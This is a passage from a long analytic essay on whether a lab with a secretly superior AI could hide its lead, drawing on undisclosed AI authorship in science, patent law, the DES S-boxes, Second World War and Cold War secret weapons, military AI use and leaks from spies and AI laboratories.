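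Undisclosed help from AI is common in published science. Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves". They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. He and Bu (2025) examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed any use of AI.

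Most of those authors probably used AI to polish their English, so the studies give little evidence about who had the ideas. They do show that a reader who notices machine-made prose has no reason to suspect anything unusual. The word-counting method also works only on large collections of text, and the owner of a superior model could tell it to avoid the words being counted.

### Would anyone have believed in 372 human discoveries?

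The manuscripts that OpenAI published in October are a good test of this question because outsiders can imagine them under human names. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who had produced one of them, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Kontorovich thought a related result deserved a second medal. Another manuscript lowers the exponent that measures how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, from about 2.37 to 2.25.

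One such paper by a specialist in the field would have been astonishing but believable, but hundreds at once would have been implausible even under hundreds of different names. By one ranking that thezvi cites, the collection settles 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Suppose mathematicians normally settle five of those a year, a number invented for this example. They would settle ten or more by luck only about once in 31 years, so someone who secretly added five a year would be close to the limit of what luck could explain. Releasing all 90 at that pace would take 18 years, and the holder's rivals would find many of the same proofs long before then.

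The holder might release mathematical results faster by crediting them to people who used public AI models. One commentator quoted by thezvi claims that agents running on released models had already solved some of the problems. If so, mathematicians would have an innocent explanation for the easier results, though not for the hardest.

Many of the manuscripts would also have failed to pass as human work because of their style. The Australian Computer Society's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. A holder that wanted to present the papers as human work would have to rewrite them, and a human co-author would have to understand them first.

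A person who passes off an AI's proof as their own can run into trouble even if the proof is correct. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper with a version in Lean, a proof-checking language. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not match, although Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a valid solution. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. A human author would have to explain how they came to present two different proofs as one.

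OpenAI argued in August that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. The company also had a commercial reason to credit its model, since the proofs advertise the model. A laboratory hiding its lead would not want that publicity and would have no such objection to claiming human authorship.

### A dispute over an enzyme

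In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene sits beside a row of repeated DNA sequences, somewhat like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

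*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how copies of Claude searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention. Other scientists had published the genome of one of the viruses that carry these enzymes in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but had not described the tandem repeats.

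Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published. They had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three of those years, and Mestre had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user's conversations and that its biologists could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

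Mestre admits he can't show that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists brought more knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

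Scripps News also quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. Finkelstein was questioning how much Claude did alone, but the team's expertise shows how easily Anthropic could have left Claude out. The team could have published the paper as its own work, and readers would have assumed that the 21.5-hour search took several months.

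Mestre's challenge would have been much more dangerous if Yoon and colleagues had hidden Claude's part. When two groups claim the same discovery, each can be asked when it first saw the crucial evidence. Yoon and colleagues rely on the transcripts of Claude's sessions to show how it noticed the repeats. If they couldn't show the transcripts, they would have no notebook entry for that moment, and would have to forge one or refuse to answer. The more valuable a discovery is, the more likely someone else is to be working on it and to ask.

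### Authors and inventors in law

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, tells journals not to accept chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy. It also asks authors to disclose how they used AI. An editor can retract a paper over a false disclosure but has little means of discovering one. Journals don't usually ask for research notebooks, and a mathematician may not keep any.

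Patents are riskier. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to list his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on patent applications. An American appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. The US Patent and Trademark Office revised its guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. It asks whether a person conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who received a finished design from an AI would struggle to meet that test.

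Patent rules give the owner of a secret AI a reason to lie about who the inventor is. An application that names the AI as the inventor fails, and one that names a person who conceived none of the invention may be invalid. The patent office normally accepts the applicant's word about who the inventors are, so the lie would probably succeed at first. But named inventors sign a declaration, and a wilfully false one can bring a fine or up to five years in prison. Competitors sued over a valuable patent also look for ways to invalidate it, and their lawyers can question the inventors under oath about how and when they had the idea.

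Patent offices also publish most applications 18 months after filing. An AI lead of a few months would be over by then, but a group with a longer lead would reveal a dated list of its inventions to its rivals. It could spread the applications over many companies, as the Omegas do, but each company would need its own plausible inventors.

A holder can avoid these risks by keeping an invention as a trade secret. This works for a manufacturing process inside a factory, but it works badly for a drug, because a chemist can buy a tablet and identify the molecule.

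### The DES tables

Someone can also publish the result of secret knowledge without publishing the knowledge. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its security depends heavily on eight small tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, reviewed the design, and the S-boxes changed before publication. Neither IBM nor the NSA explained why.

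In 1976, Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford found patterns in the tables that chance was unlikely to produce, and they worried that the NSA had hidden a weakness it could exploit. The agency had also favoured a short key, which made the suspicion more reasonable. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though it had indirectly helped with the tables. Many cryptographers remained suspicious.

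The patterns in the DES S-boxes turned out to be a defence against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published around 1990. The attack encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the difference passes through the cipher. It easily broke several other ciphers, but against DES it needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, which made it almost useless in practice. When Biham and Shamir replaced the S-boxes with random ones, DES became much weaker.

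Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet because the NSA feared that explaining the tables would reveal the attack, which worked on many ciphers. The secret lasted about 16 years, although the standard was public and experts had good reason to study it.

The unexplained change to the DES tables made outside cryptographers study the cipher harder, but they guessed the wrong motive and couldn't work out the attack from the defence. Once Biham and Shamir had discovered the attack, differential cryptanalysis, they could see from the tables that the designers had already known about it. A published design remains as evidence that rivals can re-examine when they understand more.

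In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needed about 2⁴³ messages. The S-boxes resist it much less well than they resist differential cryptanalysis, so the designers probably had not known about it.

### What a product gives away

Customers and rivals test products, take them apart and imitate them. At the end of August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without explaining who had made its processor. Within a week the Canadian firm TechInsights had opened a phone and reported that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the chip with a seven-nanometre process, although American export controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making such advanced chips.

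The phone showed that SMIC could make some of these chips, but not how many it could produce or how many came out faulty. The American commerce secretary said that she had seen no evidence of production at scale. A product generally shows the minimum its maker is capable of, but it can also make the maker seem more capable than it is. A few months later, some observers took the five-nanometre chip in a Huawei laptop for another Chinese advance, until TechInsights found that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made it in 2020.

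Products that give customers access to an AI reveal more about a lead, because customers can ask the model any question. Competitors can also reduce the lead by training their own models on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Products that an AI merely designed are easier to pass off as human work. A buyer who takes apart an excellent battery learns its chemistry, and a rival may be able to copy it, but neither learns whether a chemist or an AI discovered it, or how long the work took. The AI becomes a likely explanation only when one company, or a group of connected companies, has too many such successes in unrelated fields.

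A company can attract less attention by selling something weaker than its best. The Omegas do this when they keep realistic actors out of their films and when they reserve their best computer chips for Prometheus. The cost of doing this depends on what the company holds back. Suppose a rival's device is worth $100 to each buyer and costs $60 to make, and the rival will cut its price to $60 if it has to. A buyer then gains $40 by choosing the rival, so the company with the secret AI must offer a gain of at least $40 to win the sale.

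| What the holder sells | Worth to the buyer | Cost to make | Highest price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its best device | $200 | $60 | $160 | $100 |
| A slightly better device than the rival's | $110 | $60 | $70 | $10 |
| A copy of the rival's device, made more cheaply | $100 | $20 | $60 | $40 |
| A slightly better device, made more cheaply | $110 | $20 | $70 | $50 |

A company that sells the slightly better device gives up nine-tenths of the profit. If the AI has also found a cheaper way to make it, the company keeps half, and buyers see a good but ordinary product. Rivals could still suspect something from the price, or from the company's accounts if it publishes them. A secret AI would therefore be easier to hide if the company used it to improve manufacturing rather than the products themselves.

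A company that holds back can also respond to a rival very quickly, and a quick response can reveal what it had in reserve. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it put its best model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI announced its own solution a week after starting. The model was already good enough when the rumour arrived, but nobody outside the company could have known that until OpenAI had a reason to use it.

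## What happens to a secret technology after its first use in war?

An army has a stronger reason to study an enemy's new weapon than a company has to take apart a rival's new product, because its soldiers will keep dying until it finds a way to counter the weapon. It may learn only that the weapon exists, or it may work out the principle or recover a working sample. Five technologies, four from the Second World War and one from the Cold War, show how much time their owners had before the enemy could counter them.

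### A radar captured in its first week

On 30 January 1943 British bombers first used H2S, a radar that mapped the ground beneath them at night. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* reports that fewer than 30% of sorties had been bombing within three miles of the aiming point. By April, with H2S and a radio-beam system called Oboe, about 60% did.

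The British bomber radar H2S worked at a wavelength of about nine centimetres, far shorter than German radars used. It depended on the cavity magnetron, a British invention that generated powerful radio waves inside a solid copper block likely to survive a crash. Three nights after its first mission, a bomber carrying H2S came down near Rotterdam and the Germans recovered the set.

The head of radar development at Telefunken, a leading German electronics company, had thought such short waves useless because he expected targets to reflect the narrow beam away, as a mirror would. On 15 January the German air ministry had declared that its closure of the laboratories working on them was irrevocable. The captured radar led Germany to reverse that decision, according to Bauer (2004), *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*. A committee of experts first met on 22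 February, less than three weeks after the crash. The experts had a design to copy and, perhaps more important, proof that the approach worked.

The Germans also developed Naxos, a receiver that showed the direction of H2S transmissions. Shortages slowed work on both Naxos and the radar copies. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the committee's minutes meeting by meeting. According to the minutes, workers built three or four Naxos sets a day by hand, and there were too few valves and magnets for the radar copies. Naxos first flew experimentally on 11 September, and night fighters carried it from November.

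H2S then became a danger to the bombers that used it. Crews tended to leave it on throughout a flight. German ground stations could also follow the transmissions, and on at least one occasion they did so when the bombers were only 40 miles from the British coast. General Schmid, who reorganised the German night defences, called H2S "the most reliable basis for plotting the enemy's courses".

Oboe stayed useful for longer because most of the system was in England. Ground stations guided each aircraft by radio and signalled when to drop the bombs. The RAF introduced Oboe in December 1942, and the Germans had little success against it until they shot down an aircraft carrying it in January 1944. Within a week they were jamming the signals, and O'Dell reports that the hit rate fell from 90% to less than 25%. The British had expected this and switched to shorter wavelengths, but kept sending the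 old signal so that the Germans would go on jamming it, which they did for more than six months.

### Strips of foil over Hamburg

Window consisted of strips of metal foil cut to half the wavelength of the enemy's radar, or about 27 centimetres for the main German sets. A bundle of them produced an echo like an aircraft's. Anyone who found a strip could measure it and make more. Both sides had the idea early in the war, and the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that each held back from using it for fear that the other would copy it.

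The British first used Window, strips of foil that reflect radar, on the night of 24 July 1943. On the way to Hamburg, 746 bombers dropped 92 million strips, which produced echoes on German radar equivalent to about 11,000 aircraft. The RAF lost 11 bombers, or 1.5% of the force. It would have lost about 54 at the 7.2% rate of a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier.

The advantage shrank quickly. In three more raids on Hamburg within ten days, the RAF lost 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% of its aircraft. German controllers stopped trying to steer each fighter from a radar station. Instead, they broadcast a running commentary on the bombers' route, and fighter pilots looked for targets by eye. The clouds of foil helped to mark the route. The Germans first used this method on a large scale on 17 August, when they shot down 7% of the bombers attacking the rocket research station at Peenemünde.

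By early 1944 most German night fighters had a radar that Window did not affect. But Window still confused the radars that aimed anti-aircraft guns. On 24 March 1944 strong winds scattered the foil, and radar-guided guns brought down about 50 of the 72 bombers the RAF lost that night.

Accounts differ on how well the Germans had prepared. O'Dell writes that tests of the German version of the foil in 1942 so horrified Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked. But *Düppel considerations*, from the Centre for German Communication and related Technology, lists official instructions from October and December 1942 to work on countermeasures, and a January 1943 report that proposed distinguishing aircraft from foil by how their movement changes the echo. Engineers demonstrated a device of this kind on 10 August,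 less than three weeks after the first Hamburg raid, which would hardly have been possible if they had started from nothing in July.

The British were probably right to wait until July 1943. The Germans adjusted within weeks, and might have done so in 1942 too. The RAF had only 88 four-engined bombers in January 1942, compared with 978 in July 1943, so a few weeks' advantage was worth far more in 1943. In Axelrod's model, a surprise is best saved for this kind of occasion. The British also used the delay to protect their own radars before German bombers dropped foil over England in October 1943.

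### Keeping the duds out of reach

The proximity fuze was a tiny radio device that made a shell explode when it came near its target. Without one, gunners had to score a direct hit or set a timer in advance. The American cruiser *Helena* first fired shells with the fuze in combat on 5 January 1943, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *January 1943*.

To protect the secret of the VT fuze, the Americans had to keep unexploded shells away from the enemy, so at first they used it only over deep water, according to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*. They knew the danger because the British had recovered a German magnetic mine and worked out how it functioned. Allen reports for the Warfare History Network that the British and American chiefs of staff also banned using any weapon with the fuze where the enemy could recover and copy it.

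Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, knew that the fuze was easy to defeat, but he kept this from the armed forces because he believed they would otherwise refuse to use it.

Japanese pilots could see that American ships had become more dangerous to attack. Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* credits the fuze with dramatically reducing the pilots' chances of survival. But the ships were also getting more guns, better radar and more experienced crews, so heavier losses did not show that the Americans had a new fuze.

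In 1944 the Allies used the proximity fuze against German V-1 flying bombs over England. That December they fired it at German infantry in the Battle of the Bulge, where the Germans may have captured some. The magazine Flight Journal cites an American intelligence estimate from February 1945 that Germany would need at least six months to put a copy into production. Germany surrendered less than three months later.

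### Stealth aircraft

The American government announced in August 1980 that it was developing aircraft that were hard to detect by radar. The first of these to enter service, the F-117, flew in June 1981, and for years its pilots trained only at night from a remote base in Nevada. When one crashed in California in 1986, the Air Force closed off the area and reportedly left pieces of an older jet there for souvenir hunters to find. The Pentagon released a blurred photograph of the F-117 in November 1988.

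Mahnken argues that the United States disclosed the F-117 and the B-2 stealth bomber deliberately, to influence the Soviet Union. The United States also seems to have misled the Soviets about how stealth worked. According to Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), French intelligence had obtained a list of the Western technology that Soviet spies were seeking, which allowed the Americans to feed them false information tailored to the list. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The evidence for the deception campaign comes partly from one of its chief architects, who had reason to present it as a success.

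The F-117 first dropped bombs in combat on 20 December 1989, during the American invasion of Panama. Panama's air defences were weak, so the raid showed little about how well stealth worked. In 1991 F-117s flew about 1,300 missions against Iraq without a loss, which showed other air forces that stealth worked.

On 27 March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117, an American stealth aircraft. They used old Soviet missiles and a long-wavelength search radar, which the aircraft's shape and coating were less effective against. The Americans had also flown predictable routes. The Serbs had no sample of the aircraft to study before they shot it down, though they recovered the wreckage afterward. The United States flew the F-117 until 2008 and never lost another to enemy fire.

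| Technology | First use in combat | What the enemy obtained | First effective answer | Time from first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2S | January 1943 | A damaged set, three nights later | Receivers on night fighters, November 1943 | 9–10 months |
| Oboe | December 1942 | A downed aircraft, January 1944 | Jamming, within a week | 13 months |
| Window | July 1943 | The strips, the same night | New fighter tactics, August 1943 | 24 days |
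| Proximity fuze | January 1943 | Possibly some fuzes, December 1944 | None before the war ended | More than 31 months |
| F-117 | December 1989 | A photograph in 1988, wreckage in 1999 | Long-wave radar and old missiles, March 1999 | 9 years 3 months |

How quickly an enemy countered a new technology depended on more than capturing a sample. The Germans captured a sample of H2S almost at once but lacked the industry to exploit it quickly, while they could change their tactics against Window without any new equipment.

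### When to show a secret weapon

Green and Long use *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate why a secret weapon can't deter anyone. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but does not announce the machine in time to prevent an attack.

In "Conceal or Reveal?", Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry have more reason to reveal secret capabilities than most scholars had thought. The choice depends on how unique the capability is and how well the rival could respond. A state should conceal a capability if it has no substitute for it and the rival could easily counter it.

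CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s known through East German intelligence, shows why a state might keep a capability secret. It was allegedly meant to disrupt the Soviet command of nuclear forces by exploiting weaknesses that the Soviets could have repaired fairly easily. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepts of Soviet air defence radio traffic. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways of listening and could expect the Soviet air defence forces to resist an expensive change of procedures.

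The main evidence concerns submarines. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring told Moscow anyway, the Soviets did make them quieter, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their tracking ability.

According to Holmes (2020) in *Article Review 145*, Soviet submarines later withdrew to protected waters near home as their missiles' range grew and Western methods of hunting them improved. In 1986 the US Navy publicly described a strategy of attacking them there. Moscow already knew its submarines were being tracked, so there would have been less to gain from secrecy, and the threat encouraged the Soviet navy to keep ships at home to guard them.

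Green and Long argue that if a government claims a secret capability, such as finding a rival's submarines, without offering proof, the rival may not believe it. A demonstration, however, may show the rival what to fix. They suggest revealing what a capability can do while hiding how it works, as the Americans did with stealth. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if secrecy prevents its users from practising with it. Historians can study only secrets that came out, so the record may omit capabilities that states successfully hid and never used.

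### What a captured drone gives away

An army can use AI to design weapons, or to choose targets at headquarters, without putting any AI in the weapons themselves. The enemy can recover AI from wreckage only if the weapon carried the software.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and select targets by itself. The drone contained a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a small AI module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines. The module's specifications are public. A version with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned, if each takes up half a byte. The hardware therefore limits the size of the AI, but not how good it is for its size.

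The owner of a secret frontier model probably couldn't fit it in a drone like this, but could use it to train a small model that does fit. An enemy who recovered the small model might test it on pictures of tanks and find it unusually accurate. The enemy might also copy it much faster than the Germans copied the magnetron. The Germans had a British set in February 1943 and were still short of magnets in July. An enemy who could read the captured model could install it on thousands of similar computers in days, although encryption would make it much harder to read.

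An army could instead run a large model at a distant site and control the weapon by radio, much as the British guided bombers with Oboe. A wreck would then contain little of value, but the enemy could jam the radio link. Jamming is a major reason both sides in Ukraine have put AI on board their drones.

An army can detect the enemy's use of AI from how often attacks succeed, even if the wreckage doesn't reveal it. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that drones able to navigate by themselves reached their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones that a pilot had to control constantly. Suppose a defending army expects 20% of attacks to succeed and thinks there is a 1% chance that the enemy has something better. If 75% succeed, the calculation used earlier for government decisions implies that the army would need to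 see about 11 attacks to be 95% sure that it does.

An enemy that saw a drone ignore radio jamming would still have to work out why. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on long optical fibres, which jamming can't stop either. Those drones leave fibre across the battlefield, so a drone that ignores jamming and leaves no fibre is more likely to be using AI.

Faster attacks are harder to interpret. Suppose AI cuts an attacker's planning from 19 minutes to one, roughly as in the US Air Force's DASH experiment, and finding and reaching the target still takes 20 minutes. An enemy would see the total fall from 39 minutes to 21, and might attribute the change to missiles stationed closer or drones already in the air.

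### AI that stays at headquarters

An enemy may also notice that an attacker has found people or equipment that were supposed to be hidden. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day war by killing senior Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists, some of them at home. The Associated Press reported that Israeli intelligence had used AI to sift the data behind its target lists. Iran looked mainly for human spies, and its police said they had arrested 21,000 suspects during the war. Iran also told officials not to use devices connected to public networks. Israel did have agents in Iran, so Iran's explanation was partly right, as was the German belief in Allied radar.

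Iran can reduce the data that an AI analyses by restricting phones, even if it never learns how good the AI is. A countermeasure can therefore weaken one source of intelligence even when it is aimed at another. The Germans might similarly have damaged Ultra by cutting their radio traffic because they feared direction finding.

American newspapers reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro about six weeks earlier. Nothing left in Caracas could have shown this, and the public still doesn't know what the model contributed. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, American forces said they had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The American commander later confirmed that his staff were using AI to sort through data. The Iranians could count the explosions, but a high count on the first day wasn't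 proof of AI use, because the Americans might have spent months preparing the target list.

AI that only helped design a weapon leaves even less evidence. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with an antenna that a computer program had designed by trial and error. It looked like a bent paper clip, so an engineer might have guessed that nobody drew it by hand. A better explosive or a quieter propeller would rarely look so strange, and an enemy could copy it without needing to know who had designed it.

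The pace of new designs could be more revealing. The Germans demonstrated their first countermeasure to Window within three weeks because they had worked on it beforehand. If a state kept producing countermeasures within weeks to weapons it had never seen, its enemies would suspect spies first, but might eventually suspect AI.

If Green and Long are right, states should probably be more open about some military uses of AI than others. The US Air Force has little reason to hide that AI speeds up its planning, because other countries are building similar tools and an enemy can't easily stop the Air Force from planning faster. A state would have much more reason to hide an AI that found submarines from faint patterns in sensor data, because it would probably have no equally good substitute and a rival that learned of the AI could change where and how its submarines sailed.

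## Would spies or insiders expose the lead first?

A spy, an angry employee or somebody's carelessness could expose a hidden AI lead, even before its holder has used it. The Soviet Union, for example, learned from a spy ring that the US Navy was tracking its submarines.

### The bomb and the decrypts

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who did know, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, while working on the British bomb project, and continued after he joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, had approached the Soviets on his own in October 1944 and described the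 same weapon. Neither man knew about the other, so Moscow could check their accounts against each other.

Because people had leaked the secret, Stalin knew about the bomb long before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945. Germany's leading physicists learned of it only after it was used. The British were holding ten of them in a country house fitted with hidden microphones, and when the news came over the radio, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it.

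The Americans took years to find out about the spies. In 1949 their codebreakers identified Fuchs from old Soviet telegrams, and he confessed the following January. They identified Hall too, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors would have had to reveal in court that the Americans could read the telegrams. Hall died in 1999 without facing charges.

Ultra had a similar leak. John Cairncross worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and gave Moscow decrypts of Tunny, a teleprinter cipher that the German high command used. Some may have helped the Soviet army prepare for the Battle of Kursk. Germany kept using the cipher until the end of the war, and the British did not get a full confession from Cairncross until 1964.

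A rival that learns a secret from a spy has no reason to tell anyone else, and acting on the information too openly would expose the spy. A laboratory could therefore lose its lead to one government's spies and believe for years that nobody knew about it.

### Grimes's formula

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret lasts when many people know it. He assumes that each person has the same small probability *p* of exposing it in a year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people know the secret, the chance that it has come out after *t* years is

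$$L=1-e^{-t\,\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each came out. For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, he used figures of 30,000 people and six years, which gives 4.09 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. Misconduct at the FBI's forensic laboratory, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 per million.

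With the lowest figure, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 0.4% chance of coming out in a year and a 2% chance in five years. For 5,000 people the chances are 2% and 10%, and the secret would have an even chance of lasting 34 years. On these numbers, a laboratory's staff would be unlikely to expose a lead of a few months.

Grimes's original paper contained an error that affected secrets whose keepers die or leave. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noticed that in one graph the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Commenters in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) also questioned the mathematics. In March 2016, Grimes published a *Correction* that replaced the faulty step with one that adds up the risk year by year, and he reused the new version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature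 of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The results for secrets kept by a constant number of people did not change.

The corrected formula still treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks, so that average can never exceed one. The chance of exposure within a year is therefore at most 63%, even if a million people know the secret. Replacing 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* with *pN* removes this limit and hardly changes the figures above.

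The larger weakness is in the data. Grimes deliberately counted every employee of the National Security Agency as a keeper of the PRISM secret to get the lowest possible *p*. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be a hundred times higher. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) points to a bias in the opposite direction, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did.

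Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that none of the three whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Snowden and the others discovered what colleagues were doing and reported it. Hagen replies that they were still insiders, but agrees that the size of the whole institution is a poor guide to how many people could have found out. At a laboratory, the people who could find out would include contractors, customers and curious colleagues as well as the team that built the model.

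### What has leaked from AI laboratories

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed details of its next model. Its publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). The files included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic blamed human error, closed public access to the files after a reporter called, and confirmed that it was testing a model it called "a step change" in performance.

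Days later the company leaked the source code of its coding tool, again by accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The Mythos secret would probably have come out soon anyway, because selected customers were already trying the model.

OpenAI's earlier leaks came from people talking. In November 2023 Reuters reported that staff had written to the board about a project called Q*, reportedly an advance in mathematical reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, ten months later. In 2024 journalists reported on a model code-named Orion months before OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. Rivals learned from these reports that something was coming but very little about how good it was, and outsiders guessed at the rest.

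People also revealed a secret use of AI when unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* about Claude's role in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The newspaper published its report 41 days after the raid. Reuters could not immediately verify it (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). The military had access to Claude through Palantir, a data company that works for the Pentagon. After the raid, an Anthropic employee allegedly asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used, according to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026).

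The employee had a reason to ask, because Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, as Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) notes, and the raid reportedly included bombing. Three organisations with different rules knew something about the operation, so more people could talk or might object. A government that built and ran its own model would avoid this problem.

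Staff who protest in public have revealed less about capabilities. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he published a letter warning that the world was in peril, but it described no unreleased model. Later that month hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, but they did not disclose their employers' research. Many such employees own shares in the company they criticise, and all have signed confidentiality agreements.

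Even the anonymous sources who spoke to Mills in November put no figure on the gap between the hidden models and the public ones.

### Theft, and how well laboratories guard against it

Between May 2022 and April 2023 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the chips and software in its AI data centres to a personal account. He was also setting up a company in China. Google did not discover the copying until the end of 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken its secrets before he was due to join OpenAI.

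Neither man is accused of stealing a finished model. But a rival can learn whether a lead exists without the model, by reading what employees write to each other. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their research. The company told its employees that April but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The *New York Times* reported the break-in in July 2024.

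Laboratories still keep these conversations in places that outsiders can reach. Anthropic and OpenAI both do much of their work on the messaging service Slack, and thezvi's *AI #192* reports that friendly security testers recently got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software. Spies who got in the same way would not announce it.

The standard assessment of laboratory security is a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, which listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, or parameters. RAND described five levels of protection, the highest of which would withstand the best efforts of the most capable states, and thought that no laboratory could reach that level soon without government help. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened the defences for its best model but said it was not claiming to be able to stop the most sophisticated insiders. That year Gladstone AI, a consultancy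 that favours a stronger government role in AI security, published a report based on interviews with former laboratory staff and security officials. Gladstone thought that China might already have access to every leading American laboratory, but did not prove it.

### A leak rate for AI laboratories

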